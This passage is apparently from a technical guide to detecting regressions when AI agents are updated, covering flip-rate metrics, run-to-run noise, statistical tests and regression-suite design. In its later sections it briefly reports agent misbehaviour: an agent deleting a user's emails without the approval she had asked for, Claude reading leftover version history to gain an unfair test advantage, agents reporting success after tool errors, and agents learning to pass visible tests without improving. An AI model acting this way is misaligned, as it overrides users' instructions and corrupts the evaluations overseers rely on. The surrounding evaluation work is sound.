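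Matsuno and Sakuma (2023), in *A Robust Backward Compatibility Metric for Model Retraining*, measure compatibility by whether the new model is at least as accurate as the old one in the neighbourhood of each case. They estimate both accuracies from the most similar cases. Suppose an agent fails one hotel booking that it used to complete, but its successes on the ten most similar bookings rise from seven to nine. An ordinary flip count records a loss, while the neighbourhood comparison records an improvement.

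Averaging over similar cases makes the result less sensitive to a single unlucky run. But if an update breaks a booking that a user makes every week, that user has still lost it, even if similar bookings work. Averaging also assumes that similar cases need similar behaviour, which isn't always true of agents. In the tool-calling experiments described earlier, complete and incomplete requests looked almost the same but needed opposite behaviour. Averaging over them could hide the loss of one behaviour behind an improvement in the other.

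### What to report

The right measure depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

| Purpose | Measure | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how many of all requests will newly fail | Negative flip rate over all cases | 5% |
| Estimate how much working behaviour users will lose | Regression rate or compatibility score | 7.1% or 92.9% |
| See whether users' knowledge of the agent's failures still holds | Negative flip impact or backward error compatibility | 20% or 80% |
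| Compare update methods across models of different accuracy | Relative negative flip rate | 28.6% |
| Protect a particular group of users | Regression rate for each kind of task | 50% if all ten broken tasks are among 20 bookings |
| Check whether the agent still fails in familiar ways | Wider rate that includes changed wrong answers | 12.5% if 15 of them change |
| Judge work that has grades | Share of scores that fall, and size of the falls | Needs graded results |
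| Catch slower or more expensive successes | Compatibility score with a time or cost limit | 83.6% if 13 tasks become too slow |
| Estimate the harm to users | Weighted losses and gains | 26 hours lost per month |

For an agent in daily use, the regression rate is the best single figure to report beside the success rate, because it describes the tasks people may have come to depend on. Whichever figure a team chooses, it should also publish the four cells (130, 10, 20 and 40), so that readers can calculate every measure in the first table and can't be misled about the denominator. The compatibility score and backward error compatibility are not enough on their own, because neither formula contains the 20 repairs.

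The four totals don't show which tasks broke, so the team also needs to keep the results for each task. Backward Compatibility ML's *Project Overview* describes an open-source library with charts that show where two models' errors overlap and how the incompatible cases are distributed across classes. Keeping each task's results also lets the team change the weights later if people turn out to rely on a task nobody had thought important.

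## Telling a real regression from random variation

An agent that passes each of 200 tests 99% of the time will pass all 200 in 13% of full runs, because 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. A rule that requires every test to pass in a single run would therefore reject a harmless update 87% of the time.

The ten negative flips in the 200-task example could also be due to chance. Suppose the incumbent always solves 120 of the tasks, never solves 40, and solves each of the other 40 half the time, for an average of 140. Over two runs, each unreliable task has a one-in-four chance of passing first and then failing. Two runs of the same unchanged agent would therefore show, on average, ten negative flips and ten positive ones.

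The candidate's overall gain is harder to explain by chance. Under the same assumptions, the difference between two runs of the incumbent has a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 4.5 tasks, so a gain of ten tasks would be unusual. The results would be fairly good evidence that the candidate is better overall, but very weak evidence that it broke anything.

### How much identical runs differ

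In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 coding agents, each a different combination of model, harness and settings, ten times on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks. The gap between the best and worst of an agent's ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 63.5% of tasks on an average run. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 76.2% at least once but only 49.1% every time.

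Some of these runs used a temperature of zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next word fragment. Results still varied, because small rounding differences on the servers can change which fragment is most probable. In one pair of runs, a model wrote the same 93 fragments and then phrased its next thought differently. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

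An agent's score on one long task can vary far more between runs than its average score does. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, one agent's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though the researchers reset the software before every run.

Variation like this is easy to mistake for the effect of a change. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), which describes a system that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases, reports tests with some components removed. Those components run after the system has ranked the possible diagnoses, so they can't affect the ranking, yet accuracy on 624 patients moved by as much as 2.4 points. Someone who didn't know the order of the steps might have concluded that one of the components was harmful.

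### Reliable change on individual questions

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) looked for the lasting effects of updates by asking each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. The questions covered physics, law, psychology and economics, and were put to two pairs of small open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. A statistical test, explained below, classified each question as reliably improved, reliably deteriorated or neither.

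| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Reliably improved | 11.0% of questions | 15.3% |
| Reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

The models gained 1.6 and 2.8 points overall despite losses on more than a tenth of the questions. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, while both improved in the other three subjects.

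For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared these results with the usual method of asking each question once at temperature zero. The single run missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions (42%). Of the 329 changes it flagged, 83 (25%) weren't reliable. The 25% is a share of the flagged changes, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of unchanged questions. The single run wrongly flagged only about 5% of the unchanged questions.

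### Calculating the reliable change index

Cacioli's test comes from clinical psychology, where therapists use the reliable change index to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. For a model, let *p*₁ be the share of the old version's ten answers to a question that are correct, and *p*₂ the same share for the new version. The calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate how repeatable the scores are. Cacioli split each question's ten answers at random into two groups of five and calculated the correlation *c* between the two sets of scores across all the questions. Because each group has only half the answers, a standard correction gives the reliability of the full ten as *r* = 2*c*/(1 + *c*). The median over 1,000 random splits was 0.973 for Llama 3 and 0.966 for Llama 3.1.
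2. Convert reliability into measurement error, SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*), where SD is the standard deviation of the scores across questions. For Llama 3 this is about 0.35 × √0.027 ≈ 0.058, and for Llama 3.1 it is 0.062.
3. Combine the two errors: *S* = √(0.058² + 0.062²) ≈ 0.085.
4. Divide the change by the combined error: RCI = (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/*S*. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as reliable, because chance alone should produce one only about 5% of the time.

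Suppose Llama 3 answers a question correctly nine times out of ten and Llama 3.1 six times. The index is (0.6 − 0.9)/0.085 ≈ −3.5, which counts as a reliable deterioration. A fall from nine to eight gives about −1.2, which is too small to count as one.

The index uses the same standard error for every question, even though a model's score doesn't vary on a question it always gets right and varies a lot on one it gets right half the time. If the model gets a question right half the time both before and after the update, the standard error of the difference between two sets of ten answers is about 0.22, not 0.085. The index would count a gap of two answers in ten as reliable, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* (Chalmers and Campbell, 2025) describes the same fault in clinical use,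 with false alarms in the middle of the scale and missed changes at the ends.

Fisher's exact test avoids the shared error by using each question's own counts. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if both versions had the same success rate. For the fall from nine to six successes in ten, that probability is 30%, so the evidence of a regression is weak. If the counts were 45 and 30 out of 50, the probability would be about 0.1%.

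### How far to trust Cacioli's figures

Despite this fault, many of the changes are too large to dismiss. Among the questions classed as reliably changed, the median shift was 50 points for Llama and 90 points for Qwen. The Llama count is less certain, partly because the paper gives conflicting figures. The 10.3% in the table corresponds to 206 deteriorated questions, but a separate breakdown lists 270, or 13.5%.

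Cacioli could not measure change on over half the questions, because both versions scored at the limits of the scale. The paper therefore excludes 1,048 questions from its closer analysis of Llama and 1,348 from that of Qwen. The rates could be quite different on other questions or with larger models.

Some of the apparent decline is also regression to the mean. If a model gets a question right ten times out of ten, partly by luck, its score on the next ten tries can only stay the same or fall. Of the 187 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, it did worse on 105 and better on none.

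The same effect can distort a regression suite built from tasks that the incumbent passed once. In the 200-task example, an average run's 140 passes would include 20 lucky passes on unreliable tasks. If someone saved all 140 tasks as tests, the unchanged incumbent would fail about ten of them on its next run. Evaluators therefore need to compare the candidate with fresh runs of the incumbent, not with the runs used to choose the tests.

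Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many deteriorations chance could produce. For Qwen, the 95th percentile across shuffles was 299 deteriorations, more than the 254 actually observed. This shows only that deteriorations were not unusually common compared with improvements. The test can't show whether individual questions really changed, because the shuffling apparently moved each question's ten answers as a block. A question that fell from ten right answers to none would still count as changed after a shuffle, but in a random direction. Giving Qwen's 560 changed questions random directions would produce 280 deteriorations on average and 299 or more about 5% of the time, which matches the shuffled result.

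### A larger test on newer models

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, applied a stricter method to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, on specialist knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following precise instructions. They counted a change on a question only if it passed Fisher's test, corrected for testing many questions, and moved the success rate by at least 20 percentage points. When they shuffled individual answers between versions, the method found almost no false changes.

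The average score rose in six of Xu and Wu's nine comparisons, but in each of those six, between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions reliably regressed. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes failed, so these rates would probably be lower on easy everyday work.

They then drew one answer per question from each model to simulate a single run. Across the nine comparisons, these single runs missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions, including ten where the new model happened to look better. Of the 175 negative flips in these runs, only 87 were reliable regressions. Someone counting flips from a single run can therefore get roughly the right total but many of the wrong questions.

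### Run the incumbent against itself

Before testing a candidate, an operator can measure the noise by running the unchanged incumbent several times on the whole test set. The differences between those runs show how much scores would vary after an update that had no effect. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports ten evaluations of one unchanged harness on the same 20 games. Scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, and pairs of evaluations differed by 4.7 points on average. In that set-up, a four-point drop after an update would be very weak evidence of a regression.

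A few runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each unmodified agent three times and used the variation to judge single runs of modified ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times an estimate based on three runs. Looking at each task separately gets more information from the same runs by showing which tasks are unstable. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, one unchanged agent passed 15 of 32 test cases in all five runs, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16.

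Measuring noise only on the parts an update left alone saves money but can underestimate the noise. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) tests methods for rewriting the documentation that tells agents how to use their tools. Huang first estimated the noise from tools whose documentation no method had edited. For one model, this suggested that chance never made identical documentation look at least 10% cheaper to use, but repeated runs covering every tool gave a rate of 9.2%. The unedited tools had much steadier results, probably because the methods tended to edit tools that caused trouble.

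Both versions should attempt the same tasks, so that task difficulty affects them equally. In the 200-task example, comparing results task by task gives the five-point gain a standard error of 2.7 points. The standard error would be 4.5 points if each version had attempted a different random set of 200 tasks. The paired test for accepting an update relies on this smaller error.

Running both versions with the same random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, also helps when the environment makes such choices, such as what a simulated customer wants. But the runs can still diverge once the versions take different actions, and many commercial models don't offer fully repeatable output, so the operator still needs repeated runs.

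### Choosing the number of repeats

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the drop the operator needs to detect. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, calculates that detecting a 10-point drop on one task takes about 100 runs, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. At $5 to $15 a run, checking 50 tasks once would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

That figure fits a case where the operator already knows that the incumbent succeeds 90% of the time. If its success rate also has to be measured, each version needs roughly this many runs per task:

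| Incumbent's success rate | Candidate's success rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 220 |
| 90% | 60% | 35 |
| 90% | 40% | 15 |
| 90% | 10% | 5 |

An operator can therefore find tasks that have broken almost completely with a modest number of runs, but detecting a small decline on an individual task usually takes too many runs to be practical. Detecting a small decline in the average over many tasks takes fewer runs. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, on their 500 tasks, nine full runs of each agent would usually detect a two-point difference in the average, and 36 would usually detect a one-point difference.

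More repeats don't make up for having too few tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of an average score (the square of its standard error) as

(*b* + *w*/*R*)/*N*,

where *N* is the number of tasks, *R* the number of runs per task, *b* how much success rates vary between tasks, and *w* the average variation between runs of the same task. Repeats shrink only *w*/*R*. If the question is how the agent will do on these same tasks, *b* drops out and repeats help a great deal. If the question is how it will do on new tasks, *b* remains.

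In the 200-task example, *b* is 0.16 and *w* is 0.05. With one run per task, the standard error is 1.6 points for the same tasks and 3.2 for new ones. Ten runs per task would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points for the same tasks, but only to 2.9 for new ones. On the 99 programming problems that Zhou and colleagues tested, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the uncertainty about new problems by only 14% for the median model. They suggest estimating *b* and *w* from a pilot of two or three runs, then spending the rest of the budget on more tasks.

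Operators can also save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. Bhardwaj uses a sequential test that, after every run, divides the probability of the results so far if the task has regressed by their probability if it hasn't. Suppose a regression means that the success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. Each failure then doubles the ratio, because failure is twice as likely at 80%, and each success multiplies it by 8/9. With the same error rates as before, the operator declares a regression when the ratio reaches 18 and clears the task when it falls to about 0.1. Five straight failures would be enough to declare a regression, and 20 straight successes would be enough to clear the task.

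In Bhardwaj's experiments, this reduced the number of runs by 78%. If the budget runs out before the result crosses either limit, the verdict is "inconclusive", which is more informative than a forced pass or fail. The operator has to set the limits in advance, because checking an ordinary test after every run and stopping at the first alarming result would push the false alarm rate far above 5%.

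### Testing many tasks and rerunning a few

If each of 200 tasks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing an unchanged agent could produce ten of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Xu and Wu used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tasks. The operator ranks the 200 probabilities from Fisher's test from smallest to largest, finds the last position *k* at which the probability is no more than 0.05 × *k*/200, and flags all tasks up to that position.

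To flag ten tasks, for example, the tenth probability must be at most 0.25%. With ten runs of each version, a task that used to pass every time would meet that limit only if it now passed two runs or fewer. Three passes would give 0.31%, slightly above the limit.

Running every task often enough for this test would be wasteful, because results on most tasks never change. It takes fewer runs to try both versions a few times on every task, then do more runs on the tasks where the candidate did worse. The first pass can't be too short, though. If an update lowers a task's success rate to 50%, a single run will miss the problem half the time, but three runs have an 88% chance of showing at least one failure.

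The operator has to judge the suspicious tasks on the second set of runs alone. These tasks were picked because their first results looked bad, so including those results would exaggerate the loss, just as the best-scoring of several candidates tends to look better than it is. Both versions need fresh runs. *AutoScientists* (2026), a system in which teams of agents improve a shared program, similarly accepts an improvement of no more than twice the usual noise only after a second run confirms it, because each accepted version becomes the baseline for the next comparison.

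Other measures can help testers choose which tasks to rerun. Sheng and Lu tested whether measures such as the new model's confidence could predict which correct answers an update would break. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple maths, while the difference between the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same answer more often helped with harder maths and code. No measure worked best everywhere, so it would be safer to use them to add tasks to the rerun list than to remove tasks from it.

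### What zero failures prove

An agent that passes every run may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *f*, it passes *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *f* gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
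| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, the drug may still cause it.

The bound applies only to the kind of work sampled. Running ten tasks 30 times each gives 300 results, but they are weak evidence about an eleventh task. The runs also have to be independent. If all 300 relied on one saved copy of a web page, they wouldn't show what happens when the page changes.

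Ordinary runs aren't enough to catch rare but serious failures. Suppose an update makes an agent delete the wrong files in one run out of 10,000. A test of 300 ordinary runs would miss this 97% of the time, but an agent used 10,000 times a day would delete the wrong files about once a day.

A targeted test creates the conditions in which the failure is likely. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong files only when two folders have the same name, which happens in one request in 1,000, and it makes the mistake in one in ten of those cases. Thirty runs with same-named folders would have a 96% chance of exposing the failure. But someone has to think of the condition first. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' permission experiment, repeating the original tests would not have exposed the unsafe edits, because none of those tests covered delegated permission.

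### Graders and environments that change

Sometimes an agent's score changes because the grader is inconsistent, even though the agent's work is the same. Many evaluations use a language model to judge answers, and *MARO* (2026), a study of answering questions about policy reports, cites evidence that such judges can change their verdicts even at temperature zero. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, researchers had a judge grade the same saved runs three times. The standard deviation of the agents' success rates was 0.8 to 0.95 points, close to the 0.7 to 1.2 points when they reran agents from scratch.

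Small grading errors can look like regressions. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct results at random, two gradings of the same 140 successes will show about three negative flips. An operator can measure this by saving each run's full record and grading it more than once. The operator should also grade both agent versions' records with the same version of the grader, since a change in the grader could make either agent version look worse.

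Regrading doesn't remove errors that the grader makes every time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. A faulty test could reject a good new solution on every run, and the operator would see what looks like a consistent regression. Someone needs to read a sample of the failures before counting them as regressions.

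Even a working grader can be stricter than users need. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions under strict grading, but only 0.04 points lower when the grader ignored minor formatting differences. The loss matters mainly to software that needs the exact format, as did the extra text that GPT-4 added around its code in 2023.

The environment can change too. A website's layout may change, a service may slow down, or a company may update a model without notice. Even automated program tests can be affected. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 7.3% of runs failed because they exceeded a time limit, and the same code can pass or fail such a limit depending on how busy the testing machine is.

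Recording a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, makes some changes easy to spot. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for comparing coding agents cheaply, records one for each task and its environment. A checksum can't reveal a change inside a remote service, so the operator should also alternate runs of the two versions instead of testing the incumbent one week and the candidate the next. If both start failing a task around the same time, the cause is probably outside the update. The update is the likelier cause if the candidate keeps failing while new runs of the incumbent succeed.

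## Building the regression suite

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released a version of its coding agent, Claude Code, with a new system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of testing before the release had shown no regressions, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop that the original tests had missed. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after the release.

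Ordinary software tests can leave even larger gaps. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write edits to the control code of an open-source coding agent. Of the 470 edits they kept, 217 changed the agent's behaviour and 253 preserved it. The project's own tests rejected only 25.3% of the behaviour-changing edits. They then generated a new suite by planting small faults in the code and favouring tests that detected many of them. This suite rejected 59.9% of the behaviour-changing edits and wrongly rejected 4.0% of the behaviour-preserving ones. In the part of the code that reads the model's text commands, detection rose from 4% to 56%.

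### Collecting successes and repaired failures

Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and with the checks developers already do by hand before a release. Teams with a live product can find more cases in their bug tracker and support queue. A task is clear enough to use if two experts would independently agree on whether an answer passes.

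It also helps to write a known good answer for each task and confirm that it passes, because the grader may be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader rejected 96.12 because the listed answer was 96.124991. After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

The rest of the suite comes from logs of successful work. In the 200-task example, the operator would start with the 140 tasks the incumbent solved and rerun them to remove any it passed by luck. Anthropic recommends keeping these tasks, which the agent should pass nearly every time, separate from harder ones that measure progress. Once the agent solves a hard task reliably, that task can move into the regression suite. If the operator accepts the candidate, its 20 newly solved tasks could move the same way.

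Repaired failures need tests too, because an agent may not remember the repair. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) showed three coding agents the security tests their code had failed, and the agents fixed the fault 85.7% of the time. In a new session, the agents introduced the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of attempts at later tasks, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

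Each repaired failure needs at least one test on a different task where the same fault could occur, because repeating the original task doesn't show whether such a repair carries over to other tasks. When the fix stayed in the conversation, the fault appeared in 13.9% of attempts at variants of the same problem, down from 36.7%. On different problems with the same type of vulnerability, it appeared about as often as before. In Anthropic's training material, the team that handled the incident is responsible for writing these tests.

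### Grouping cases by behaviour

A random sample of past successes will often leave out rare kinds of work. If five of the 140 successes were refund requests, a random suite of 14 tests would have a 59% chance of including none of them. Grouping the cases by kind of work and choosing some from each group avoids this.

Yi and colleagues' Self-Regression-Test builds a regression suite for each of an agent's skills. It groups behaviour by what a skill does and which tools it calls in what order. For each skill, it stores a random sample of up to 64 past runs, including failures. Cutting the limit to eight runs reduced coverage of old tasks from 86% to 66%, while raising it to 128 added just one percentage point. Keeping only the most recent runs worked less well than random sampling because it threw away early failures.

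The groups should also reflect the conditions in which people use the agent. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused it to keep clearing reasoning on every later turn, so the agent lost the record of why it had done things. The change got through code reviews, automated tests and use by staff, which Anthropic attributes partly to the bug appearing only in resumed sessions. A suite that tests only fresh sessions would miss it.

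Requests that look alike but call for opposite behaviour belong in separate groups. When Anthropic tuned web search for its Claude app, it tested both questions that needed a search and questions the model could answer from memory. Testing only the first kind could have produced a model that searches for almost everything. Similarly, an agent that should ask for missing details needs tests with complete requests as well as incomplete ones.

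### Outcome, trace and negative checks

In Self-Regression-Test, a language model turns the stored runs into eight tests per skill. Each test has a reworded version of a past task, a check and a severity label. The table gives an example of each type of check for the passage-ranking skill described earlier.

| Type of check | What it verifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The answer is still right, even if the wording differs | The answer gives the same date as the verified one |
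| Trace | The agent still takes a required step | It removes duplicate passages before ranking them |
| Negative | A known failure has not returned | The top results do not repeat a passage |

A program decides each check where possible. When a check depends on meaning, five language-model judges vote.

Yi and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the edit that swapped in a new ranking model but lost the step that removes duplicates. When a search returns no duplicates, the edit passes the outcome checks but fails the trace check, which looks for the step in the record of the agent's actions. The system then sends the model that wrote the edit the failing input, the required step and a description of what happened instead. The model restores the step and keeps the new ranking model, and the revised edit passes the same tests.

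In another test, on 300 harmful and 300 harmless edits, the system missed 20% of the harmful edits with outcome checks alone and 11% with all three types of checks. In a separate experiment, removing the negative checks increased the loss of accuracy on old tasks from 7.3 to 11.4 points.

Trace checks can easily become too strict. Anthropic warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer did not expect. A trace check should therefore require only the steps that matter, such as removing duplicates before ranking. Even these checks will raise false alarms. Self-Regression-Test wrongly blocked about 10% of edits that replaced one tool with an equivalent.

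Outcome checks that compare answers word for word have a similar fault. When Yi and colleagues required exact matches, the system rejected 33% of proposed updates instead of 14%, and accuracy on new tasks fell from 60.9% to 54.1%.

Exact matching also gave less protection when users phrased a request differently. For 300 updates, the researchers hid some reworded test inputs from the system. Updates checked against saved answers passed 97.2% of the visible tests but only 71.0% of the hidden ones. Updates checked with Self-Regression-Test passed 96.1% of the visible tests and 90.3% of the hidden ones.

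The choice of model to write the tests also matters. Yi and colleagues tried 25 pairings of agent and test writer. For each of the five agent models, the worst test writer was that same model, probably because it overlooked the same problems in both roles.

### Behaviour that the task score omits

An agent can complete a task and still skip something the user needed it to do. *LPS-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a booking request that leaves the group, payment method and date unclear. One agent chooses these details itself and books, while another asks the user first. A test that checks only for a completed booking would score the agent that guessed higher.

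The grading instructions in *HINTBench* (2026) suggest trace checks for such cases. Under them, a run is unsafe if the agent takes an irreversible action without the user's confirmation, skips a required check before a destructive action, or reports success after a tool returns an error.

Real incidents can show what conditions to test. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She believed the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised their conversation. A regression test for this failure would give the instruction early, continue until the agent summarises the conversation, then check whether it still waits for approval.

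The record of tool calls may not show which emails the agent deleted. If the agent used a general shell command instead of a dedicated email tool, a simple check could flag the unapproved command but not identify the lost emails. The test should therefore use a simulated mailbox and inspect its contents afterwards.

An agent that refused every request would pass all these checks. In the permission experiment described earlier, Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore recorded both unauthorised actions and whether the program finished the work it was allowed to do. An operator can do the same by pairing each test where the agent must ask or stop with one where it should go ahead.

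Self-Regression-Test missed 47% of edits that caused irreversible external actions, such as sending something before checking it, and 34% of edits that left settings behind for later calls to pick up. Each of its tests starts from a reset environment, so it can't reveal faults that develop across several calls. Running several tasks in a row in the same simulated environment would expose more of these faults.

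### Severity and the decision to commit, repair or reject

Each test is labelled either critical or a warning. When an agent proposes an edit to a skill, Self-Regression-Test handles it as follows:

1. It runs the edited skill on the skill's saved tests.
2. If every test passes, it commits the edit.
3. If critical failures make up more than half of all the tests, it rejects the edit and keeps the old skill.
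4. Otherwise, it returns the failures to the model that wrote the edit, which can try up to three repairs. Each repair faces the same tests and the same rules.
5. If any test still fails after the last repair, it rejects the edit.

With eight tests, the system rejects an edit immediately only if it has at least five critical failures. But it also eventually rejects an edit with a single warning that the model can't repair. The labels affect which edits the system accepts, because an edit rejected immediately gets no chance of repair. Without the labels, the system rejected 17.5% of proposed updates instead of 14.1%, and the loss on old tasks rose from 7.3 to 8.4 points. An operator might want a stricter rule for the worst failures, such as immediately rejecting any edit that causes an unauthorised payment.

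A merged skill must pass the tests of both original skills, and after a deletion the remaining skills must pass the deleted skill's tests. New skills have no history to test against, so the system accepts them all without tests and writes a suite later. It could therefore miss a regression in which a new skill receives requests that an older skill handled better.

The tests stay fixed while the model repairs an edit. Yi and colleagues found that 9% of the edits accepted after repair made the agent worse on old tasks, and that this rose to 24% when the system wrote new tests around the edited skill at each repair attempt. New tests can be easier than the ones the edit failed, or can define the edit's fault as correct behaviour.

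### What Self-Regression-Test achieved

Yi and colleagues tried the system with four methods for updating skills on three collections of tasks. In all 12 combinations, agents with the tests ended with accuracy on old tasks 8.3 to 11.4 points higher than agents without them. Accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. The tests added about 14% to the running time in the default set-up.

The benefit was largest in a stream of 1,000 update rounds, where the tests cut the loss on old tasks from 18.7 points to 7.3. Without repairs, the loss would have been almost the same (7.6 points), but accuracy on new tasks would have been 57.7% instead of 60.9%, because the system would have rejected useful edits that the repairs saved.

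Reusing the same tests across updates mainly saved time. Writing fresh tests for every update protected old tasks just as well, with a loss of 7.1 points, but added 23.1% to the running time. With fresh tests limited to the same running time as saved ones, the loss was 8.9 points.

The system did less well on changes made by people. The researchers ran it on 204 past changes to a public collection of agent skills, 23 of which had later needed a fix for broken behaviour. It rejected 16 changes, including 7 of those 23, but would have committed another 12 of the 23 without flagging a problem. Some of the other changes may also have caused harm that nobody fixed.

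The tests also helped human reviewers. Eighteen software-engineering students judged whether edits preserved old behaviour. They were right 54.8% of the time when they saw only the changed text, and 84.6% when they also saw the tests and results. Their median time per edit fell from 95 seconds to 61.

### How much loss a suite still allows

Coverage puts a limit on the damage an accepted update can do, provided that the tests are reliable. Suppose an agent has *n* old tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, and the suite covers a share *C* of them. Let *dᵢ* be the old score on task *i* minus the new one. If passing the suite guarantees that no covered task gets worse, then *dᵢ* ≤ 0 for every covered task. An uncovered task can lose at most its whole score, so *dᵢ* ≤ 1. There are (1 − *C*)*n* uncovered tasks, so

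average loss = (1/*n*) Σ *dᵢ* ≤ (1 − *C*)*n*/*n* = 1 − *C*.

In the 200-task example, a suite that covered 100 of the incumbent's 140 successes would have 71% coverage. An update could pass every test and still break the other 40 tasks, a loss of 29 points on the old tasks. Yi and colleagues measured coverage of 71% to 89% under different ways of maintaining the suite, which would allow losses of 11 to 29 points.

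The bound's main assumption is that covered tasks can't get worse, but some did. After an accepted update, 4.0% of covered tasks lost some of their score, compared with 18% of uncovered ones. Covered tasks still accounted for 58% of the overall loss because they made up 86% of all tasks. One reason covered tasks got worse is that the researchers counted a task as covered if it belonged to the same behaviour group as a test, even if no test checked that particular task. If a covered task fails with probability *ε* despite the tests, the limit on the expected loss becomes 1 − *C* + *εC*. With 86% coverage and an *ε* of 4%, this is about 17 points instead of 14.

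The bound also applies to a single update, and holds over a series of updates only if every suite covers the same tasks. If each new suite left out a different 14% of the tasks, eight updates would be enough for every task to go untested at least once.

### When several skills change together

The bound assumes only one skill changes at a time. Two edited skills can each pass their own tests and still fail together. For example, one skill might start saving a value in a new format that the other can't read.

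Yi and colleagues tested 180 cases in which the agent edited two skills that relied on the same helper code. With separate tests for each skill, 28.8% of the cases ended with at least one skill broken. Adding tests that ran both edited skills reduced this to 18.4%.

In one study, joint tests caught 71% of the failures between skills that separate tests had missed. With five skills, the figure fell to 52%. An operator can avoid some of these failures by accepting edits to connected skills one at a time and running all their tests after each edit. In the two-skill cases, checking the edits in sequence still left at least one skill broken 24.6% of the time, so joint tests remained useful.

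### Keeping some tests hidden

An agent that sees its tests can learn to pass them without getting better at the work. The tests used to guide repairs are unsuitable for a final check because the model sees the inputs it failed. An operator needs a separate hidden set for that check, ideally with several tasks from each behaviour group.

*EvoSkill v2* (2026) sets aside hidden tasks before it writes the first skill and never sends them or their scores to the machine that runs the updating agent. Cleaning up between runs also matters, because in some of Anthropic's internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

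Even test results can reveal information about the tests. *VERSE* (2026) describes a system that tells the updating agent which validation tasks its latest edit fixed or broke. The system also uses those tasks to choose the winning version, so their scores can overstate how well that version will do on new work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a stricter method that releases only the overall pass rate on the hidden tasks. If an engineer studies a failure on a hidden test to fix the agent, that test should move to the visible suite and a new hidden test should replace it.

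Small hidden sets provide little evidence of whether an improvement is general. In the largest trial in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible tasks and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. The researchers take this as evidence of a general improvement, but 10.5 points amounts to only two of the 19 hidden tasks. They skip the hidden set when they have fewer than 20 tasks in total.

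### Retiring and replacing tests

A test can preserve an old mistake. Suppose an agent has always left refunds out of monthly sales totals, and the suite stores those totals as correct. An update that includes refunds would fail the test even though its totals are right.

Yi and colleagues recreated this problem by recording faulty answers from 60 skills as correct and then proposing the right fix for each. The suite blocked 31% of the fixes. They then added a rule that retires an outcome test when the candidate's answer contradicts the test but matches an independent answer key. With this rule, the suite blocked 8% of the fixes, and the share of harmful edits that the system missed rose only from 11% to 12%. The rule can't help if the answer key is wrong or there isn't one.

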